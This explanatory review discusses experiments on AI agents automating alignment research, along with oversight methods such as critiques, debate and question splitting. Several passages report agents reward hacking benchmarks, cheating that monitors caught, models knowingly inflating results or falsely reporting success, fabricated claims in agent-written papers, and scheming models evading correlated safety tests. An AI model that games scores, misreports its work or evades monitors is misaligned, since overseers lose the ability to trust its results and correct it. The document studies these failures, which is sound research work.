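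The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made less progress, although they still reached almost three times the human score. In earlier development runs, agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed workflow, and much worse when they had to work from a large pool of ideas that Claude had written in advance, partly because many ideas that sounded reasonable failed in practice. Reviewers in the studies by Si and colleagues also had trouble telling which research proposals would work, but these agents could find out within hours.

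The human score is a fairly weak baseline, because two people tuned old methods for a week while the agents had 800 hours and could invent new ones. The agents could also submit any number of times, so some of the 0.97 may come from selecting submissions that happened to suit the test data.

Results on other data are more informative. The best method scored 0.94 on a mathematics task and 0.47 on a coding task, still twice the human baseline. Another leading method scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on coding.

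Wen and colleagues also tried one method on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which could be due to chance. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the study, describes this as the agents' most effective method, but the technical report identifies it as one that had scored 0.78. The researchers suspect that their way of extracting the larger model's own preferences was too simple. The agents' ideas may still work at scale, since this was a single trial, but the original score didn't predict this result.

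### Ten alignment failures

In the second experiment, agents could less easily succeed by exploiting a single dataset. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, studied ten ways models behave contrary to their developers' intentions, including deception, revealing private information and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for a way to train the behaviour out of a small open model.

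Four other agents first surveyed the published research. Each research agent then proposed a method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and submitted its code to an automated monitor. Each approved method trained for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the trained model, and the other agents could read the result and reuse the code. The search lasted up to 48 hours.

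The score combined three to five benchmarks. For each one, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. They then took the geometric mean, which lowers the score when results are uneven. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third has an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of 40%. If a method closes none of the gap on even one benchmark, it scores zero.

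Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They mostly persisted in audits with Petri, a tool in which one language model tries to provoke the bad behaviour in conversation and scores the replies. When agents optimised a single benchmark instead of several, the improvement didn't generalise.

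Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but their check could miss sizeable losses. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The test was too small to detect drops of less than about 11 to 13 points, so each drop was within its own margin of error. But a drop in all ten cases suggests that the methods did make the model worse at following instructions.

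For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea, and Chen and colleagues implemented the proposals. For each of the seven failures, the agents found a method that beat the best human proposal, after an average of 6.4 hours of search.

The researchers never saw a result or had a chance to revise, whereas the agents tried about 150 methods per failure. The best of 150 noisy scores is also likely to be a lucky one. On deception, Anthropic reported 85% for the agents and 20% for the researchers, but the first figure is for the agents' best methods and the second is the average of six human proposals. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. On three of the seven failures, no human proposal both scored above zero and passed the check on general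 abilities, but nobody could correct the proposals after the first trial.

The experiment is therefore better evidence for the value of quick feedback than for the quality of the agents' ideas. Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two sets did about equally well. On one team, five agents each started from a different human idea, but within about 20 attempts their methods were as similar to one another as the methods within other teams.

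Feedback was also cheap. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, so running five for the full 48 hours cost about $960 per failure, plus computing. Eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200.

In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This result is more encouraging than the production trial in April, but Petri was used to produce both the scores Sonnet was optimising and the final result.

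### Asking a judge for surprising ideas

On their own, the agents mostly improved conventional methods. For sycophancy, 98% of their proposals used versions of one published technique. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the search for two failures, using an LLM judge to filter the agents' ideas. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5 with web search, rated from 1 to 100 how surprising each idea would be to a researcher who knew the literature. Agents could revise and resubmit an idea any number of times, but only ideas that scored above 60 went on to training.

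| | Sycophancy | Power seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty of the best method, no filter | 39 | 42 |
| Novelty of the best method, with filter | 64 | 66 |
| Novelty of the human idea | 36 | 41 |
| Effect of the filter on the benchmark score | Better | About the same |
| Effect of the filter on the Petri audit | Worse | Much better |

Part of the rise in novelty comes from how it was measured, because language models, including the one that did the filtering, supplied the final novelty ratings. Schopf and Färber found that language models' novelty scores matched those of human reviewers poorly, so experts might not have found these methods so unusual. The mixed performance results come from only one filtered search per failure.

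Still, an unreliable novelty judge does little harm in this setting. If it rejects a good idea, the agent loses one attempt, and if it accepts a bad one, the group loses half an hour of computing before the benchmarks show that the method doesn't work. The same judge would do much more harm if each accepted idea took a researcher 103 hours to carry out, as in the study by Si and colleagues.

### Reward hacking

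Some agents in both experiments raised their scores without solving the problem. Wen and colleagues had tried to make their tasks resistant to this, but they predicted none of the ways agents got around the precautions. When they fixed one weakness, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of work, too few for a useful search. The researchers disqualified the entries they caught.

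Fresh data can expose such methods only if it differs enough from the original data. In the April experiment, some methods that exploited accidental patterns in the mathematics and coding data also did well on the harder questions reserved for testing, because those questions contained the same patterns. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing agents' ideas on entirely new datasets. Anthropic also recommends that people inspect both the methods and the results.

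The August experiment had more safeguards. The agents could not access the account that held the reserved test data. Before training, monitors checked the code against the rules and the agent's written description. Afterwards, another monitor read the full record of each attempt, including the agent's reasoning, and found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its failure, and Chen and colleagues reported none as a winning method.

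The true rate could be higher, because the agents and the monitor were the same model and may have shared blind spots. The monitor also relied partly on agents stating their intentions openly. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection and that a more determined agent could tamper with the scoring or select its results misleadingly.

### Over-optimising a learned grader

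A benchmark with correct answers can have loopholes, but every score from a reward model is an approximation. If a group trains a model to maximise that score, it may keep rising after the real quality of the outputs has started to fall, which researchers call over-optimisation.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in 2022. They used a large reward model in place of human raters, so that they could look up the "true" score of any output. They trained smaller reward models on its verdicts and then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarises the pattern they found, in which the true score first rises and then declines. When the language model wrote N answers and a small reward model chose the best, the true score followed the formula

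gain = d × (α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how much the selected answers differ from the model's usual ones. d grows slowly with N. The constant α is how fast quality improves at first, and β is how fast the grader's errors cancel the improvement.

For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.25, choosing the best of 10 answers gains 0.83 and choosing the best of 150 gains 1.00. Choosing the best of 10,000 gains only 0.81, even though the reward model gives that answer the highest score of the three.

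The same thing can happen when the grader uses a rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a model trained on rubric scores for medical answers and tested throughout on an independent medical benchmark. The benchmark score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps. By step 600 it had fallen to about 28%, while the training score had climbed from about 60% to 72%. In a similar test on science questions, the independent score fell by 22 points from its peak. Some of the decline may come from the model specialising in the training questions rather than exploiting the grader, because the independent tests used different questions.

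Researchers disagree about whether over-optimisation is inevitable. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, treats it as a "structural guarantee" whenever the score leaves out part of what people want. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a counterexample. A grader that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so picking the highest-scoring answer never lowers quality. Errors matter if optimisation can exploit them. For instance, if a grader overrates long critiques, a model can learn to raise its score by writing longer critiques that are no better.

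A group usually can't tell in advance which errors its grader will make, so experts need to keep rating new outputs as training proceeds. For research proposals, the earlier figures imply about 53 expert hours per version of the model to detect a half-point change, or about 320 hours for six versions. The grader still saves a great deal of work, since no expert could read everything a model writes in training.

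### Designing the test and finding the idea

Wen and colleagues conclude from the April experiment that the main constraint on alignment research is moving from proposing and carrying out ideas to "designing evals", meaning tests that agents can optimise without exploiting them. They also report spending "far less time understanding and verifying" the agents' solutions than they would have spent inventing them.

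The two statements are compatible, because researchers design a test once and then use it on every idea. In the August experiment, they read about 25 examples and 25 model responses before accepting a benchmark, or 200 to 300 items for the four to six benchmarks per failure. The benchmarks were then used to assess about 150 methods, and judging each additional method took almost no human time. The hard part is building a test whose results hold elsewhere, as the production trial on Sonnet 4 showed.

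This supports a version of the bottleneck claim, but a good test doesn't guarantee that agents will find good ideas. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI in which agents failed to do so. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time to invent a technique for improving a language model after its initial training. Epoch AI compared their results with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent technique by human researchers in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper, and neither had internet access.

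On a generous assessment, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But its method slowed training, and adjusting for time reduced the figure to 15%. Sol also seems to have copied earlier methods rather than invented one. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. Both models reported inflated results that their own reasoning showed they knew were misleading, and both exaggerated how new their methods were. Epoch AI's researchers had to check everything by hand, even with a numerical score.

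The training data for two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, included information about SDPO. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the technique, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several poor results. Neither fully matched the original. Owen and Bye infer that having ideas and implementing them are both still bottlenecks.

The Epoch AI result conflicts with Anthropic's less than it first appears to, because the agents were compared against different baselines. Anthropic's agents had to beat old methods that two people had tuned for a week, or proposals that nobody could revise, while Epoch AI's had to match a technique that was worth publishing because it worked unusually well. Epoch AI tested only one such technique, and agents might do better on others.

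Public records also suggest that a score isn't enough to speed up discovery. For *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, collected the history of seven optimisation problems. The problems included the NanoGPT speedrun, text compression, computer chess and the fastest known way to multiply matrices. Each has a clear measure of success, and language models had contributed to records on two of them, but METR found no clear acceleration on any. It did find clear acceleration in mathematics and in the discovery of software vulnerabilities. Companies may be making faster progress in private, which public records wouldn't capture.

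Computing power can be a limit too. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, as researchers used more coding agents and had more computing power. OpenAI expects that computing power and the tasks hardest to automate could hold back progress as other constraints ease.

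### Research without a score

Many research questions have no number to optimise. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave two agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of one unpublished paper each. One question was about the personalities that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was how to detect that new data differs from the data a model is meant to handle. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model credits, graphics processors and full internet access. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as if for a major conference.

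The authors gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done nearly all the engineering themselves, including hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, abandoned them when the tests failed and presented the failures as findings. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents used less than half of their credits.

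The agents failed even though a separate reviewing agent criticized their work and didn't accept any draft in about fifteen rounds of revision. It raised many of the objections that the authors later made, such as the use of hand-picked examples, but listed them among many minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the experiments. They also gave too much weight to an outside reviewing tool that was more lenient than the others.

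Kirgis and colleagues suggest that models may be better at judging research than at doing it. If so, a group could train models on a reliable judge's scores and might make quick progress. But both papers the reviewing agent judged were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. GPT-5.4 did reject every proposal when Ho and colleagues gave it a strict prompt. The reviewing agent was also too generous, mostly returning "weak reject" for papers that the experts considered far below the standard.

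The study has other limits. It covers two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way, so it is less likely that the particular model or software caused the failure.

*Into the Unknown* covers more fields and reaches a similar result. Nine agents each wrote 15 follow-up papers to published work in areas such as plasma physics and materials science, and scientists set the conditions for a good follow-up. None of the 135 papers met them all, and 114 failed an integrity check, usually because they claimed work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records. Comparing claims with records would have eliminated 84% of the papers before anyone had to judge the science. Even a perfect grader would have found none that met the scientists'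 standard among the remaining 21, though its scores might have helped to train agents that could write one.

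## Research that experts cannot reliably judge

A grader trained on expert ratings also learns the errors the experts share, and testing it against other experts won't reveal them. Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK government's AI Security Institute, argue that such errors could be dangerous in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

### How wrong research could pass review

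Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps check the next. Agents and human researchers study a new model and combine their findings into a safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the model is scheming against its developers. If the estimate is low enough, the developer releases the model, which then helps assess its successor. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents doing the research are honest, but argue that the assessment could still be badly wrong.

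Their first premise is that alignment research includes tasks that are hard to supervise. Nobody can safely test a powerful model by giving it the chance to cause a disaster. Researchers instead use proxies, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and someone has to judge what a good result on the proxy implies about the powerful model. Whole fields have misjudged evidence before. Most 19th-century physicists believed light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, and gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

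The next premise is that training a model to win reviewers' approval leaves behind the errors that reviewers miss. Suppose a model's papers contain 100 coding errors, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 100 errors of interpretation, of which they catch 10%. If training removes each kind of error as often as reviewers catch it, 10 coding errors and 90 errors of interpretation remain. Reviewers of the new papers will catch 9 of each, for a total of 18 errors instead of 100. The work looks about 80% better to them, but they still miss 82 errors, down from 100.

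In this example, training improves the research, but reviewers may trust it more than they should. Training could also make the research worse if a model learns to overstate its results because reviewers like confident papers. Bowkis and colleagues add that agents may make mistakes no person would make, which reviewers don't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model being tested what the experiment is about. Agents also produce more work than people do, which leaves reviewers less time for each paper.

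Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests as evidence. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These figures show that models misreport their work, but the developers could count the cases only because they knew the tasks were impossible. The figures are weak evidence of how many errors get past a careful reviewer, or of whether human researchers would let fewer through.

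The last premise is that mistakes in safety assessments may be discovered too late. In most sciences, later experiments expose a mistaken result, but the first clear evidence of a mistaken safety assessment may be the harm it was supposed to prevent. This applies much less to models too weak to do serious damage, since a developer can withdraw one that misbehaves. Bowkis and colleagues accept that misbehaviour by current models is often easy to catch, so their argument is mainly about more capable future models.

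### Five studies with the same flaw

A safety assessment can be wrong even when each study in it is reported accurately. Suppose that, before any testing, there is a 20% chance that a model is scheming. Researchers run five studies, and none finds any sign of it. Each study misses scheming 30% of the time and never reports it in a model that isn't scheming.

If the studies are independent, a scheming model passes all five with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. The chance that this model is scheming is then

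0.2 × 0.0024 / (0.2 × 0.0024 + 0.8) = 0.06%

Now suppose that all five studies rely on the assumption that the model can't tell a test from real use. There is a 20% chance that this assumption is wrong, in which case a scheming model behaves well in every test. If the assumption is right, a scheming model passes each study 12.5% of the time. Each study on its own is as reliable as before, because a scheming model still passes it 30% of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3). But a scheming model now passes all five about 20% of the time, and the chance that this model is scheming is 4.8%, nearly 80 times the first estimate.

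| Studies passed | Risk if the studies are independent | Risk if they share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| 2 | 2.2% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 0.06% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 0.0001% | 4.8% |

Agents could produce the next five studies in a few days, but those studies would also depend on the assumption and would leave the risk at 4.8%. One equally reliable study that didn't depend on it would cut the risk to 1.5%.

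The calculation is easy here because the shared assumption is known. Bowkis and colleagues worry about links between pieces of evidence that nobody has noticed. These may come from the agents' common training, biases that the human reviewers share, or the field's standard methods. Safety engineers draw networks to show how pieces of evidence depend on one another, but they can only include the links they know of. Relying on a few key papers would simplify the calculation, but if an agent chooses the papers, the assessment depends on the agent's judgement instead.

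Adding AI reviewers may not help much either, because they tend to make the same mistakes, as Kohli's panel of nine judges did.

### Carlsmith's case for starting with what people can check

Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), is more hopeful, partly because he thinks people can already judge much of this research well. He distinguishes three kinds of work. In "number go up" work, researchers only have to check whether a measurement improved. In normal science, such as biology, they ask vaguer questions, like whether an experiment was well designed and what it shows, but they keep correcting their answers through experiments and mathematics. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people can only think and argue, and they have a much weaker record of reaching agreement.

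Carlsmith classifies research by how people can check it. He counts relativity as normal science, even though it was a great conceptual advance, because physicists could test its predictions. He also counts much of alignment research as normal science, but not conceptual alignment research, which includes proposing strategies that nobody can test yet and working out how a future system might become dangerous.

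He also distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it. A detective may believe a suspect's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and few people could invent such a story. The same story from a superintelligent suspect would prove nothing. A manager's code review might catch an employee's honest mistakes but miss bugs the employee had hidden, so the manager also needs some reason to think the employee is honest. When the researcher is an AI, evidence about the process could come from inspecting the model's internal workings, or from studying how its behaviour on tasks people can check carries over to tasks they can't.

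Carlsmith proposes automating the checkable research first. Large numbers of automated researchers could then run experiments on oversight, detecting scheming and what goes on inside models. The results would help people decide how far to trust AI systems with conceptual research. The first systems to do that research would only have to match the best human experts, which should make their work easier to judge than a superintelligence's. Companies that want to automate biology or product design also face hard evaluation problems, so he expects them to spend heavily on solving them. He warns that the solutions may come too late, and that a mistake in those fields usually does less harm than a mistaken safety assessment.

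Readers disputed the boundary between normal science and conceptual research. In the LessWrong discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, one commenter described two published estimates of how long nerve cells take to reabsorb the chemicals they release, about 1 millisecond and about 10 milliseconds. Repeating the experiments would give the same two numbers. The commenter thought one experiment had measured something else, and that ordinary science constantly depends on the conceptual work of noticing such mistakes. Carlsmith replied that once someone suggests this explanation, further experiments can test it.

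The commenter answered that somebody has to suggest it first. A researcher can usually check an AI reviewer's claim that a paper has overlooked something, but has nothing to check if the reviewer says that nothing is missing. Human reviewers overlook things too, but the problem matters more when an AI reviewer replaces people who might have noticed the gap.

Carlsmith disagrees with Bowkis and colleagues less than their conclusions suggest. He is cautiously optimistic that AI researchers as good as the best humans can be built without major advances that nobody can test. But he accepts that someone will have to combine many results into an accurate estimate of risk, which is partly conceptual work and is the step at which the five studies went wrong. His plan therefore depends on whether experiments can improve people's judgement at that step. He acknowledges that oversight methods are harder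 to test on questions without known answers, though rating arguments instead of conclusions, as Cooper and colleagues do, offers a partial test.

### Critiques that point out flaws

A model can help a reviewer by listing a paper's flaws, since checking an alleged flaw usually takes less time than finding it. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information, which fits the LessWrong commenter's worry. Litvak didn't count false alarms, and a reader who pools every system's complaints will have more of them to sort through.

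*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial of AI reviews at AAAI-26, a large AI conference. Some survey respondents praised the reviews for catching technical mistakes that human reviewers had missed. Others complained that the reviews were too long, created extra work and could mislead the people making decisions.

A critic can also correctly judge that work is flawed but misidentify the flaw. For *FindTheFlaws*, presented at the same conference, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) collected long answers in fields including medicine, mathematics and programming, and had experts mark the errors. They then asked eight models, the newest from 2025, whether each answer was flawed and what the flaw was. The table shows how often the models' explanations matched the experts'.

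| Task | Best model | Expert baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed answers to medical questions | 80% | 34% |
| Flawed arguments about whether a program works | 77% | 60% |
| Flawed arguments that reach the right verdict on the program | 40% | 26% |

The last row is the most relevant to safety assessments. When an argument reached the right conclusion by bad reasoning, both models and programmers usually failed to say what was wrong with it. Unlike a reviewer who knows that a conclusion is false, one who finds it plausible has no reason to keep looking for a mistake. Some of the failures may be reasonable differences of opinion, because the programmers often disagreed with one another, and a language model decided which explanations matched. Recchia and colleagues tested the critics alone, so their results don't show how much a person would gain from reading the critiques.

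In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested whether critiques help a judge, using weaker AI models as judges. A stronger model answered coding and logic problems, and a critic said whether it agreed. In three of five pairings of models, the judge accepted fewer wrong answers with a critic than when it heard only from the model that answered, a reduction of 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked fewer claims itself once it had a critic to summarise. Further rounds of argument after the first critique added no measurable benefit.

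### Splitting a judgement into parts

A model can also break a hard question into smaller ones, so that a person only has to judge each part. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this with 416 online raters and 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was lying. Google's Gemini divided each question into parts, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. Shi and colleagues took the most common answer from three raters.

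| Accuracy of the raters | Without help | With the question split |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Questions that Gemini got wrong alone | 36.2% | 21.8% |

The raters' overall accuracy rose slightly because they followed Gemini when it was right, but they also followed it more often when it was wrong, which is when an overseer is most needed. On one set of unsafe plans, the share they recognised as unsafe fell from 89.7% to 84.9%. Overall accuracy alone would have made the method look successful.

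This did not test splitting alone. On one of the eight sets of questions, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts, so the raters were mostly approving its answers. The comparison between conditions was also observational, so other differences between them may have affected the result. Raters might judge more independently if they had to answer each part before seeing the model's answer.

Another model, Claude Sonnet, was right on 65.3% of the questions, and the unassisted raters were right on a further 12.7% of the questions, which Sonnet got wrong. Choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would therefore have reached 78.0%. But Shi and colleagues couldn't find a dependable way to tell whom to trust on a given question. Even the best rules for choosing between a person and a model did 0.3 points worse, on average, than always relying on the better of the two.

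Bowkis and colleagues raise the more basic difficulty that some of the parts will still need expert judgement, such as how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a large one. Someone also has to put the parts back together. In the example of the five studies, a reviewer could judge every study correctly and still combine them into an estimate that was far too low.

### Debate

In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a judge decides who is right. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018, hoping that a false claim would be harder to defend than to expose. Irving also co-wrote the paper with Bowkis, which expresses doubt that existing forms of debate can handle correlated evidence.

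In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about unfamiliar technologies. About half the human judges started with a mistaken belief. Reading a debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while talking to a single AI advocate, assigned either the true or the false claim, didn't improve it. The gain is encouraging, but guessing would score 50%, and the percentages imply only 92 judges, too few to show that their final accuracy was better than chance.

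Combining several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting the judges discuss the debate afterwards added nothing. Among AI judges, a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but left most of the others about the same or worse.

Debaters can also win by exploiting a judge's weaknesses. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that giving one side a more persuasive style moved people's verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether or not it was right.

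Debate may be more useful in training, where a model has time to learn a fixed judge's weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising while its answers got worse. When they also trained the model to criticise its own solutions, the judge stayed about as accurate as at the start. The model's peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers.

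In early runs of the method, the critic learned to write very long critiques, which persuaded the judge to reject almost everything. Kenton and colleagues could see this happening because mathematics problems have known answers. They solved it by limiting critiques to 150 words, but a complicated objection may not fit within that limit.

On questions without known answers, a debate may reveal what the debaters believe rather than what is true. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that, on subjective questions, models argued more persuasively for positions they already held. If both debaters believe the assumption behind the five studies, neither has much reason to attack it.

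### Training on easier tasks

The remaining approach is to train a model on tasks that people can judge and hope it does equally well on those they can't. Carlsmith gives the example of physics problems at three levels of difficulty, of which people can check only the first two. Researchers could train a model on the first level and test it on the second. If it did well, they would have some reason to trust it on the third.

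That inference is weaker when the hard task differs in kind as well as difficulty. Bowkis and colleagues consider training a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will learn to design better ones. If the existing tests don't really measure honesty, the model may learn to predict their results perfectly without learning anything useful about honesty.

Experiments that train models on easier examples and test them on harder ones have given conflicting results, even for ordinary tasks. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) describes some studies in which training on easy examples worked almost as well as training on hard ones, and others in which it barely helped. The agents in the April experiment by Wen and colleagues worked on a related problem, and one of their methods gave no clear improvement at production scale.

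Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, looked for conditions that make methods for separating true statements from false ones fail. They tested these methods on Llama 3.1 models, either training a simple detector on easy comparisons of numbers or using no correct answers at all. When the statements also differed in some more noticeable way, most methods detected that difference instead. With political statements, for instance, they detected the speaker's leaning better than whether the statement was true.

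Performance also fell when nearly all the training examples were of one kind, as they would be in a search for rare malicious code, and when some questions had no definite answer. No method reliably did well, and combining several only partly helped. These were fairly old models that answered without reasoning first, so newer ones may do better. But all three conditions are common in alignment research.

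Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing these remedies on work that specialists can judge but other people can't. Non-specialists would judge the work using critiques, debate or some other aid, and researchers would compare their verdicts with the specialists'. Another option is to use problems that scientists solved after a model's training data ended, so the answer is known but the model hasn't seen it. Either test could show that a method fails, but a success would be weaker evidence, because the method would still have to work on questions that no specialist can answer.
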